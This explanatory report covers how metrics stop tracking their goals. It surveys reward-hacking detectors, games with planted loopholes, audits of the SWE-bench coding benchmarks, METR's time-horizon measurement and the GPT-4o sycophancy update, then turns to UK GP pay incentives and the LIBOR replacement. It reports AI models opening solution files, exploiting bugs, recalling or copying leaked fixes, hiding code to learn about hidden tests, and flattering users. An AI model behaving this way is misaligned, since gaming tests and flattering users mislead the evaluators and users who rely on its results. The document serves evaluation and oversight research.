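A judge that can't tell hacks from honest work within source A or source B can still reach an AUROC of 0.9 by recognising the source, if most of the hacks are in A and most of the clean transcripts are in B. In RH-Detect, about half the transcripts from each source are hacks, so recognising the source can't raise the score that much. Weighting the sources equally lowers Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.962 to 0.943 and raises GPT-5 Nano's from 0.817 to 0.857.

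The same problem is much worse for detectors trained on labelled examples, since they can learn patterns specific to one collection. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to label transcripts, which raised its AUROC on new transcripts from the same six sources from 0.783 to 0.997. They then repeated the training six times, each time leaving out one source and testing only on that source. The average AUROC rose only from 0.859 to 0.895, and on one source it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A detector trained on the six sources did worse than chance, at 0.445, when tested on multiple-choice answers instead of free text.

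A developer who buys or builds a detector should ask for its results on material that wasn't used to design it, broken down by source. An excellent score on familiar material is very weak evidence of how well the detector will work on the developer's own transcripts.

### Planted loopholes that a program can check

Some of the labels these tests depend on came from other language models. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided the need for such labels by planting loopholes themselves. They took 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship, and gave the AI player access to a small set of files. Some of the files offered a way to cheat, and a simple program recorded whether the player used it.

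| Planted loophole | Games | What counts as a hack | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | 13 | Opening it | 12.7% |
| A bug in the game's code | 5 | Exploiting it | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 8 | Reading it | 17.5% |
| A file that adds text to what the opponent sees | 8 | Writing in it | 3.8% |

The rates are the share of three-game sessions in which a model hacked at least once, averaged over 12 models. The average over all four loopholes was 17.2%. How often a model exploited one loophole poorly predicted how often it exploited another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of sessions, while GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of sessions and opened the solution file in 10%.

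In separate experiments with five of the models, hacking generally became more common as the games got harder. This is a problem for using win rate to measure skill, because the hardest games are the ones that should separate strong players from weak ones. Recording the hacks lets researchers calculate a separate win rate for games without hacking, and test transcript judges against the records instead of human labels.

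The program can verify what a player did but not whether it was cheating. The instructions didn't forbid looking at other files, so a player might open one out of curiosity, and a weak player might trigger a bug by accident. Roth and colleagues argue that much of the behaviour was deliberate. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they knew the rules, then broke them, and a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. Still, if a transcript judge clears a player that opened the solution file but never used it, the answer key will count that as a miss, which many people would dispute.

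### Hacks that nobody has labelled

Researchers can plant only loopholes that someone has thought of and label only hacks that someone has recognised. RH-Detect counts any hack that its original labellers missed as clean, so a judge that catches one is marked as raising a false alarm. The reported miss rates therefore cover only hacks that somebody had already found, and undiscovered ones are probably harder to detect.

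Many of the labelled hacks are also artificial. About 85% of the 5,021 transcripts come from sources whose creators prompted a model to hack. A model told to cheat may do so more openly than one that discovers a shortcut during training, so detectors may perform better in the test than in use.

The onset study comes closer to real conditions, because nobody told the agent which feature earned the bonus. It found, for instance, that one model was repeating the word "empower". But the agent had tools that checked for common shortcuts, and each bonus left a trace that a program could count. Medical advice that gradually became more reassuring and less accurate would leave no such trace. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that subtler hacks may require human reviewers or a stronger outside evaluation.

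Developers can put a rough upper limit on how many hacks a detector misses by having experts read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. If the experts read 300 and find no hacks, the developers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain a hack the experts would recognise. Among a million unflagged transcripts, there could still be nearly 10,000 with such hacks, plus any with hacks the experts would miss.

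## Audits of metrics in use for AI systems

Reading individual cases by hand is slow, but engineers and evaluators have found serious faults this way in metrics that AI developers relied on. Two of these metrics are coding benchmarks. OpenAI created one and recommended the other, then concluded that neither reliably measured its best models.

### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a real report of a bug or missing feature, along with the code as it was before anyone addressed the report, and writes a change to the code, called a *patch*. The patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the model never sees. The rationale is that a patch passes these tests if and only if it solves the reported problem.

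Some of the tests in SWE-bench rejected correct patches. OpenAI therefore had engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500 that seemed sound. It published these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and companies began to quote their scores on it when they launched new models.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check on whether the models or the problems caused the slowdown. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and another team re-checked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of these problems had faults in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely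 difficult or impossible to solve.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three.

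The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. Faulty tests cause repeated failures, so they are probably rarer among the other 362 problems. The faults that OpenAI confirmed affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. That is well above the 5% to 10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the fact that the projects' maintainers had merged the original solutions, which shows that those solutions were acceptable but not that the tests would accept different ones.

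If nobody could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, three points above the best score at the time. A model that scored much higher would probably have had information that wasn't in the problem descriptions.

OpenAI found signs of this in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared in around version 4.1 of the software. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain that prompted the audit, though earlier models may have solved some of them too.

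To check whether models had seen the problems in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over as many as 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. The test shows that the models had seen some of the material in training, but it did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

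The audit came 18 months after OpenAI published the benchmark. Three engineers had reviewed each problem the first time and missed these faults. The later reviewers knew where to look because they had results from a model that could solve most of the other problems.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and had shown fewer signs that models had seen them in training. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. By then, the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

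OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code assessed the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks). In the other, five human engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken.

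This estimate covers the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% in the first audit. But it assumes that the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag are sound, and neither review checked any of them.

The second audit also counted tests that were too lenient, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%. Lenient tests raise scores and strict tests lower them, so the number of broken tasks is not enough to correct a model's score.

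By the engineers' figures, about 25% of tasks were broken mainly in other ways, such as strict tests or misleading instructions. If these faults had made the tasks impossible to pass honestly, scores would have stopped at about 75%. The best models passed 80.3%, so they must have passed some of these tasks. They may have guessed the hidden requirements, and some strict tests still accept a correct solution if it happens to take the expected form. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

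In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems. If two models each solve 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, but one solves 31 of the 82 faulty problems and the other only 5, then the first scores 88% on the remaining 418 problems and the second 94%.

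An audit trail should also record how the test was run. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that scores on SWE-bench Verified depend on the *scaffold*, the software that controls a model and gives it tools. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both differences are larger than the six-month gain OpenAI was trying to explain.

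### Whether maintainers would accept the code

OpenAI's first audit was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because it concentrated on problems that a model kept failing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at patches that had passed. In a study from March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches by five AI models. The patches addressed 95 problems from three SWE-bench Verified projects, and the maintainers weren't told whether a human or an AI had written each patch.

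The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as a measure of how inconsistent such reviews are, and divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of these patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the problem. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pass rate on the tests rose considerably, and so did the share of patches that passed but that maintainers judged to have failed at their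 main job.

METR's margin of error understates the uncertainty in the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on only 47 human patches, so the true value could easily be 13 points higher or lower. On METR's averages, the gap could then be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points.

METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt at each problem, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard than the tests were meant to. A company that wants working code may accept a patch that a maintainer would send back for tidying.

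A gap between the maintainers' scores and the test scores also doesn't show that the link has broken, since the maintainers' scores may still rise whenever the test scores do. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly, but the evidence is weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

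One of METR's results seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but the two findings may both be right. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's selection favoured problems with faulty tests. The maintainers were also deciding whether they would merge a patch, so they could reject one that worked but was badly written. One case in 27 is also too few to rule out a true rate as high as 19%.

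### Time horizons and cheating

METR also produces one of the best-known measures of AI progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

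In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

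The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs. For example, suppose that in 100 runs on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds without cheating in 30, cheats in 40 and fails in 30.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
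| Discard them | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Tasks of this length would be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second and well within it under the third. METR normally uses the first rule, but it doesn't consider any of the three results for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

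A time horizon is meant to measure what a model can do, which assumes that each run shows whether the model could do the task. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show this. Counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if it could also have succeeded honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Both higher figures are also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its tasks too short to give reliable measurements.

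Other choices, such as the set of tasks, also affect time horizons, but much less than the scoring rule, which changes the result for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026).

Even the figure of 11.3 hours depends on how much of the cheating METR caught. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. A missed hack counts as a success and makes the estimated time horizon too long.

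METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Relying on the trend assumes that there was no sudden jump, and the scores came from the company under evaluation. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

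METR discovered the problem within a single evaluation, compared with 18 months for SWE-bench Verified. Its staff examine suspicious runs before they publish a time horizon. Scoring runs only by which tests passed would have given GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of more than 270 hours.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

In spring 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects.

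In a longer account, OpenAI explains why its review process didn't stop the release. Its evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and A/B tests suggested the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. According to the passages quoted in ISPR's *Perils of presence*, OpenAI considered holding the update back based on these impressions alone, despite the positive results, but went ahead with the release. Willison (2025), a software developer, thinks the company's biggest mistake was overruling the testers because the numbers looked good.

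A larger A/B test would probably not have revealed the problem. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model can be more popular, at least for a while. The test measured approval on the assumption that users would like an answer because it was helpful. After the update, their approval was still genuine, but helpfulness was no longer the reason for it. The testers' impressions were the closest thing OpenAI had to an independent measure.

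OpenAI's testers had doubts about the update but hadn't identified the fault. Some testers may feel uneasy about most updates, including harmless ones. Without knowing how often that happens, nobody can say whether OpenAI should have given their doubts more weight.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but had no evaluation that tracked it before release. By contrast, the Seaquest program's failure went undetected because nobody had declared the condition that broke.

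### Monitoring after release

Some metrics turn out to have lost their link to their purpose only after a system has been in use for weeks. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that ranked content by how likely people were to click on it. Clicks increased and the usual accuracy measures were stable, but people's longer-term use of the service declined. The system had begun to favour sensational and repetitive items, and people's clicks on them led it to show more. The problem was detected after several weeks through a dip in retention, internal reviews and an analysis showing that the most-clicked items weren't the ones with long-term value.

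In another of Pandey's cases, a recommendation system narrowed its output to a few patterns that reliably attracted engagement. The team noticed after one or two weeks, when it measured how varied the recommendations were. In a third case, the metric was the error rate of a system that approved requests. When one of its data sources became slow, the system used old or default values instead of reporting an error. The logs showed no failures, but the system was wrongly approving some requests. The team discovered the problem only when it compared the times of the slowdowns with changes in the decisions.

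Pandey proposes continuously monitoring AI systems in use, tracking the variety of their outputs and the condition of their data sources, among other things, alongside the main metric. He reports that his framework detects all seven failure types he describes, while standard metrics reliably detect none. But he chose the failure types and designed the framework to catch them. The cases are his own observations of unnamed systems, so they show how such failures can happen but can't establish how often they do.

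Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends monitoring the relationship between a metric and an independent measure of quality. For every major release, a team would have experts judge the results on a fixed set of coding tasks without seeing the automated scores, then record how closely the judgments and scores agree. The tasks need to stay the same because a team that sets a new baseline from each release's output could miss a gradual decline. The team should also choose its statistic in advance, or it may try different ones until the relationship looks stable.

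A fixed set of tasks eventually becomes outdated. The automated scores may still agree with the experts on old tasks after the real work has changed, so Jarmak recommends checking separately whether the tasks resemble current work. If they don't, the team should end the old series and start a new one.

Jarmak has also built a check that uses a later outcome in place of expert judgement. It records whether each merged change is still in the code 30 days later. If the correlation between the automated evaluator's scores and survival falls below a set threshold, the software marks the evaluator as broken and blocks publication of its main results. But the check has run only on prepared examples, never on live data, so there is no evidence yet that the threshold or the outcome works.

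Survival is an imperfect measure of quality. Poor code can survive for a month because nobody has looked at it, and a project may replace good code because its plans changed. The check also lacks survival data for changes the project rejected. If the team became stricter about merging changes, range restriction would lower the correlation among the merged changes and could set off a false alarm.

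An alarm would show that the relationship had changed, but not why. Jarmak lists several possible causes: the agent may have found a loophole, the experts may have begun to judge differently, the system that records outcomes may have lost data, or the work may have moved beyond the kind of task in the sample. To tell these apart, a team needs to have kept records that it can link, covering the scores, the outcomes, the versions of the model and evaluator, and the history of repeated attempts.

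Jarmak advises against responding to an alarm by raising or lowering the score required to accept a change. Raising it puts more pressure on a metric that may already be misleading, and lowering it admits more low-scoring work. The team can still use the scores to help diagnose problems, but should not use them to decide which changes to accept until it has found the cause and shown that the scores track quality again.

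## What it costs to correct a metric

A team that stops using a metric after an alarm, as Jarmak advises, loses a useful guide if the alarm is false. When few metrics are broken, even a good detector raises many false alarms.

Suppose an organisation has 200 metrics, and 10 of them have lost their link to their goals. Its detector catches 90% of the broken metrics and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. On average, it flags 9 broken metrics and 9.5 sound ones, so a manager who replaced every flagged metric would discard more sound metrics than broken ones.

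The organisation could run a second check, with the same error rates, on the metrics that the detector flagged:

| Procedure | Broken metrics flagged | Sound metrics flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| Second check with independent errors | 8.1 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Second check that half of the false alarms also mislead | 8.1 | 5.0 | 62% |

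The 94% depends on the two checks being independent, meaning that the second check is no more likely to flag a sound metric that the detector wrongly flagged than any other sound metric. This is hard to arrange, because one unusual circumstance can cause both checks to err. If the sales firm opens several branches, satisfaction may stop tracking profit for a year because new branches have high start-up costs. A correlation test would raise a false alarm, and so might a panel of managers who looked at the same accounts.

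The people who run separate checks can also share an interest in the result. ARRC (2023), the Alternative Reference Rates Committee convened by US authorities to replace a flawed interest rate, describes a recent example in which the administrators of several financial benchmarks, and the auditing firms they had hired, attested that the benchmarks met international standards. The organisation that wrote the standards then reviewed the benchmarks and concluded that they did not. The shared error was a missed fault rather than a false alarm, but the lesson about paying for one's own second opinion is the same.

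### When a replacement is worth the cost

A simple rule is to replace a metric when

p × L × s > C

where p is the probability that the link is broken, L is the loss that a broken metric would cause over the rest of its life, s is the share of that loss that a replacement would avoid, and C is the cost of the change.

Suppose the sales firm would keep its bonus scheme for three more years if it didn't correct the metric, and giveaways would cost it £200,000 a year, so L is £600,000. Staff would gradually learn to game a new metric, so it would prevent 90% of the loss in its first year, 60% in its second and 30% in its third, which makes s 60%. New surveys, training and renegotiated pay would cost £250,000.

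Replacing the metric is worthwhile only if p is above 69%. After one alarm, p is 49% and the expected saving is about £176,000, so the firm should not replace the metric yet. If an independent second check confirms the alarm, p rises to 94% and the expected saving to about £340,000, so the firm should replace it. The second check is worth up to about £42,000, because it would lead to a worthwhile replacement after almost half of the alarms.

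The rule compares replacement only with doing nothing. If a ban on unapproved discounts would cost £10,000 and prevent most of the giveaways, the firm should try that first. The rule also assumes that the new metric would be as good as the old one if the alarm were false. If it would be worse, the firm should add that expected loss to the cost of the change.

When a metric is no longer useful, the loss is mostly the money that people keep spending on it. *How to identify when a performance indicator has run its course* (Reeves, Doran and colleagues, 2010) gives the cost of one indicator in the British general practice scheme. The indicator paid practices to measure the blood pressure of patients with diabetes, and more than 99% of them earned the maximum. The average practice received £374.40 a year, or £3.1 million nationally. But that money was wasted only if practices would have kept measuring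 blood pressure without it.

### What happened when British practices lost their payments

Reeves and colleagues had limited evidence on this question, from two indicators that officials dropped in 2006. In a sample of 150 practices, flu vaccination of patients with asthma fell substantially, but checks of lithium levels did not. The scheme still paid practices for patients whose lithium level was in the safe range, which a practice couldn't show without checking.

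*Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014), a larger study using the records of 644 practices, also found almost no fall in vaccination. The vaccination rate among patients with asthma stayed between 78% and 79% for six years after the payment ended. After adjusting for practice characteristics, the study estimated a fall of 0.7 percentage points. Lithium checks rose from 91.1% to 92.5%.

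These results don't show that practices will keep doing work that nobody pays for. Other payments still covered about a third of the patients with asthma, such as those over 65. Officials had dropped the indicator because of new evidence about the vaccine's value for people with asthma, so doctors may also have had a medical reason to give fewer vaccinations.

Kontopantelis and colleagues also examined six indicators that officials dropped in 2011, including the £3.1 million one. Five showed no significant change in the following year. Cholesterol checks for patients with coronary heart disease fell 1.2 points short of the predicted level, a shortfall of more than 21,500 patients nationally. But the scheme still rewarded practices for controlling whatever they measured under all six indicators.

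In 2014 officials dropped many more indicators, some without such a partner. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, studied 12 of them and six for which payments continued. They used electronic records from 2010 to 2017 for 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients, and applied *interrupted time-series analysis*, which extends the trend from before a change and compares later results with it.

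All 12 indicators fell below their trends in the first year, by 5.8 to 62.3 percentage points. All 12 were still significantly lower after three years, according to *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* (Isles, 2018), a University of Dundee announcement of the study. The table gives the change in percentage points for three of the indicators.

| Indicator | After one year | After three years |
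|---|---|---|
| Doctor recorded lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure | −62.3 | −71.6 |
| Patients with an underactive thyroid had a thyroid test | −12.1 | −9.2 |
| Patients with coronary heart disease had controlled cholesterol | −10.7 | −10.1 |

Performance on the six indicators that kept their payments changed little, so an overall decline in general practice is an unlikely explanation. The comparison wasn't randomised, though, because officials chose which indicators to drop.

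It is harder to tell whether care got worse or doctors only recorded less of it. Doctors have to enter lifestyle advice by hand, so they may keep giving it but stop recording it. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so a missing thyroid result usually means that nobody did the test. Minchin and colleagues conclude that changes in recording probably explain part of the decline, but that the fall in laboratory tests suggests care changed too. Isles quotes one of them, Martin Roland, advising more caution about the largest falls, which were in recorded lifestyle advice and in the number of patients with epilepsy recorded as seizure-free.

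Andrew Green of the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, disagreed that care had worsened. According to Pulse's *GP quality of care declined after QOF incentives were removed, study claims*, he argued that the scheme measured the recording of care, not the care itself, and that the number of patients having seizures would not have changed. He also said that some patients don't need annual tests, such as those with diabetes whose cholesterol is already under control. His argument about recording is convincing for advice and seizures but doesn't explain the missing thyroid tests. Those tests might have been unnecessary, in which case practices did less but patients may have lost nothing. The study didn't measure patients' health independently, so it can't show whether they did.

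Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, reviewed all the research on the scheme. Three years after payments ended for 31 indicators, the median score was 12.8 points below trend. For 14 sets of indicators, they could compare the effects of starting and stopping payment. The median score was 1.4 points above trend three years after payments began and 3.9 points below trend three years after they ended.

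Taken literally, these figures mean that many practices ended up doing worse than if the scheme had never paid them. Ho and colleagues advise caution, because scores were already rising when the payments began, and some were close to 100%. Scores may therefore have been unable to keep rising at the same rate, which would make the payments look less effective than they were.

Part of the fall after payments end may also be due to practices no longer gaming the measure. Ho and colleagues cite research in which blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were lower than those taken at other times of the year, and clustered at the target. If practices had been rounding down to reach the target, a return to accurate readings would look like a decline in care. Ho and colleagues recommend evaluating payment schemes with independent measurements instead of the data that practices report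 to get paid.

In an interview, *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, one of the 2018 study's authors suggested that payers choose at random which practices lose their incentive payments first. This would separate the effect of withdrawing payments from the effects of other changes, but the payer would still need to know whether scores had fallen because care had worsened or because practices were recording less of it.

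### Records and contracts built on the old metric

Dropping a metric can also cut off the data needed to judge whether dropping it was a mistake. The British scheme's national database stopped tracking indicators once officials removed them. Kontopantelis and colleagues had to reconstruct the scores from patients' records, and couldn't do so reliably for three of the 11 indicators they wanted to study. For one of these, a breathing test for newly diagnosed lung disease, those records showed rates close to zero, although practices had officially reported more than 90%.

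If an organisation replaces a metric, it can preserve the series by running both versions for a while. Suppose the sales firm gives the same clients its old and new surveys, and the average scores are 85 and 78. The firm can then add 7 points to later scores from the new survey to compare them with earlier years. But if staff gained 5 of the 85 points by begging for high marks, the adjustment will add those 5 points to the new scores too.

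Contracts are much harder to adjust than records, as financial firms found when they had to replace the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR). LIBOR was a set of interest rates meant to represent what large banks paid to borrow without collateral, mostly from one another. Lenders and traders used it to calculate payments on mortgages, business loans and derivatives. By 2013, investigators had found that banks had tried to manipulate the rates they submitted. Banks had also largely stopped lending to one another without collateral, so the rates were based on very few real transactions.

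The Alternative Reference Rates Committee estimated that about $200 trillion of financial contracts used US dollar LIBOR, ten times the country's annual economic output. The committee involved more than 400 organisations in replacing the rate. The replacement took from 2014 to 2023 and cost the private sector "billions of dollars and millions of hours of work". Congress also had to pass a law for contracts that didn't specify a workable replacement.

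The cost of replacing LIBOR depended heavily on whether parties could change many contracts at once. ARRC's *LIBOR Legacy Playbook* (2022) estimates that $74 trillion of the contracts outstanding at the end of 2020 would last beyond June 2023, when the remaining dollar rates were due to end. More than 90% of this was in derivatives, most of which traders could change through a clearing house's rules or a standard agreement. About $5 trillion was in other products, such as loans and bonds, and someone often had to read each contract to find out what would happen without LIBOR. Changing a bond under US law typically required every holder's consent.

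Regulators publicly described LIBOR's weaknesses in 2013, but firms kept signing contracts that used it. According to ABA Banking Journal, the total linked to dollar LIBOR grew from $199 trillion in 2016 to $223 trillion in ARRC's 2021 estimate. Each new contract was convenient for the people who signed it but made the eventual change more expensive. C in the decision rule above is therefore not fixed, and may rise while an organisation waits for more certainty about p.

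ARRC members called the final change, at the June 2023 deadline, "smooth and uneventful" (ARRC minutes, 2023). ARRC's recommendations include *fallback language*, a clause that states what will replace a rate if it ends or stops representing its market. The sales firm could likewise state in its pay agreements that it may replace the satisfaction score after a set notice period, and how it will calculate bonuses in the meantime.

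### Replacements that people game in turn

A firm that replaces a gamed metric usually keeps the same staff, who still want to raise whatever number determines their pay. John and colleagues call the resulting cycle a *proxy treadmill*, in which the people who set a metric correct it, the people being measured find a new way to raise it, and it has to be corrected again. The American job-training programme may have gone through this cycle once, if agencies responded to the later employment measure with quick fixes.

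Whether a correction is worth making depends partly on how quickly people learn to game the new metric. In the earlier calculation, the sales firm's new metric prevented 60% of the loss over three years. If staff learned to game it faster, so that it prevented 90% of the loss in the first year, 30% in the second and none in the third, the average would be 40%. The expected saving after a confirmed alarm would then fall from about £340,000 to £227,000. Replacing the old metric with another of the same kind would cost £250,000, so the firm would lose money by doing it, even though the old metric would be just as broken.

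A new metric can still be worthwhile if it does enough good before it fails. Kontopantelis and colleagues argue that officials should move payments from indicators that no longer produce improvement to new ones, since practices often improve quickly in the first year or two. Ho and colleagues' review suggests these gains are short-lived. One year after payments began, the median score was 6.1 points above trend, but after three years it was only 0.7 points above. Gaming could explain this pattern, but so could improvements already under way and scores near 100%. Whatever the cause, a payer who replaces indicators regularly should not count the first-year gain as permanent.

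### Milder corrections

Reeves and colleagues suggest reducing payments gradually instead of ending them at once, so that the payer can watch for a decline and restore the payments before it becomes severe. The lithium indicators provide slight evidence that lower payments need not cause a decline. According to Kontopantelis and colleagues, the most that an average practice could earn from these indicators fell from £1,018 to £255 in 2006, yet practices checked lithium levels at least as often as before.

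Gradual removal also gives existing commitments time to expire. According to the international Financial Stability Board (FSB), most LIBOR rates ended in 2021, but the main dollar rates continued until June 2023 so that many old contracts could run out first. For some especially hard-to-change contracts in pounds and yen, Britain's regulator required a "synthetic" LIBOR, calculated by a formula. The regulator formally declared that this rate no longer represented the market and restricted its use. However, a gamed metric keeps doing harm while it is being phased out, so gradual removal suits a worn-out metric better.

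Officials can also drop one of a pair of indicators and keep the other, as they did with lithium. The scheme's cholesterol indicators for patients with coronary heart disease suggest that keeping the second can limit the decline. In 2011 officials stopped paying practices to test these patients' cholesterol but kept paying them to control it, and testing fell only 1.2 points below the predicted level. In 2014 they dropped the payment for control too, and recorded control fell by 10.7 points in a year. These figures come from two studies that measured different things, so they aren't directly comparable. The scheme also counted patients without a recent test as uncontrolled, so part of the larger fall may reflect fewer tests.

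Pairing works only if the remaining indicator is sound. If practices are rounding down blood pressure readings, an indicator for blood pressure control will keep them taking readings, but it will also keep rewarding the rounding.

A third option is to keep collecting the metric but stop basing decisions on it. Scotland did this in 2016, when it abolished the payment scheme to reduce paperwork and give doctors more time with patients, but continued to collect data on some of the indicators. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland's results on 16 indicators with those in England, where payments continued. The comparison avoids a weakness of the earlier studies because Scotland ended payment for every indicator, not just those officials had chosen to remove.

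One year after the change, 12 of the 16 indicators had fallen significantly relative to England, and after three years 10 were significantly lower. The largest three-year difference was 40.2 points, for recording a care plan for patients with serious mental illness. The share of patients whose blood pressure met the scheme's main target was 12.7 to 18.5 points lower, depending on their condition. Flu vaccination and the use of drugs to prevent blood clots in coronary patients did not differ significantly after three years.

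Collecting the data therefore revealed the decline in scores but did not prevent it. The data could not fully explain the decline, because doctors recorded care plans by ticking a box and had less reason to tick it once the payments ended. Removing the payment can change what a score represents even if its definition stays the same. The 16 indicators also do not show whether patients benefited from the extra time with their doctors that the change was meant to provide.

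The sales firm would face the same difficulty if it kept its satisfaction survey but removed the bonus. Scores would probably fall as staff stopped giving products away, which would be welcome, but they might also fall because staff stopped answering the telephone promptly. To distinguish these causes, the firm would need a record that the bonus had never affected, such as the telephone system's log of waiting times.

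## When the detector becomes a target

The telephone log is a good check on the satisfaction score because nobody's pay depends on the log. If head office began to reward branches for short waiting times, staff could answer every call immediately and then put the client on hold. The log would still show short waits, but it would no longer show whether clients were getting help.

Any detector can also lose its link to its purpose. People use its verdicts to judge metrics, so the verdict is itself a metric, meant to show whether another metric is still linked to its purpose. They rely on it because broken metrics set off alarms and sound ones mostly don't. That can stop being true once a clean verdict earns something, such as a bonus for a manager or permission to release an AI model.

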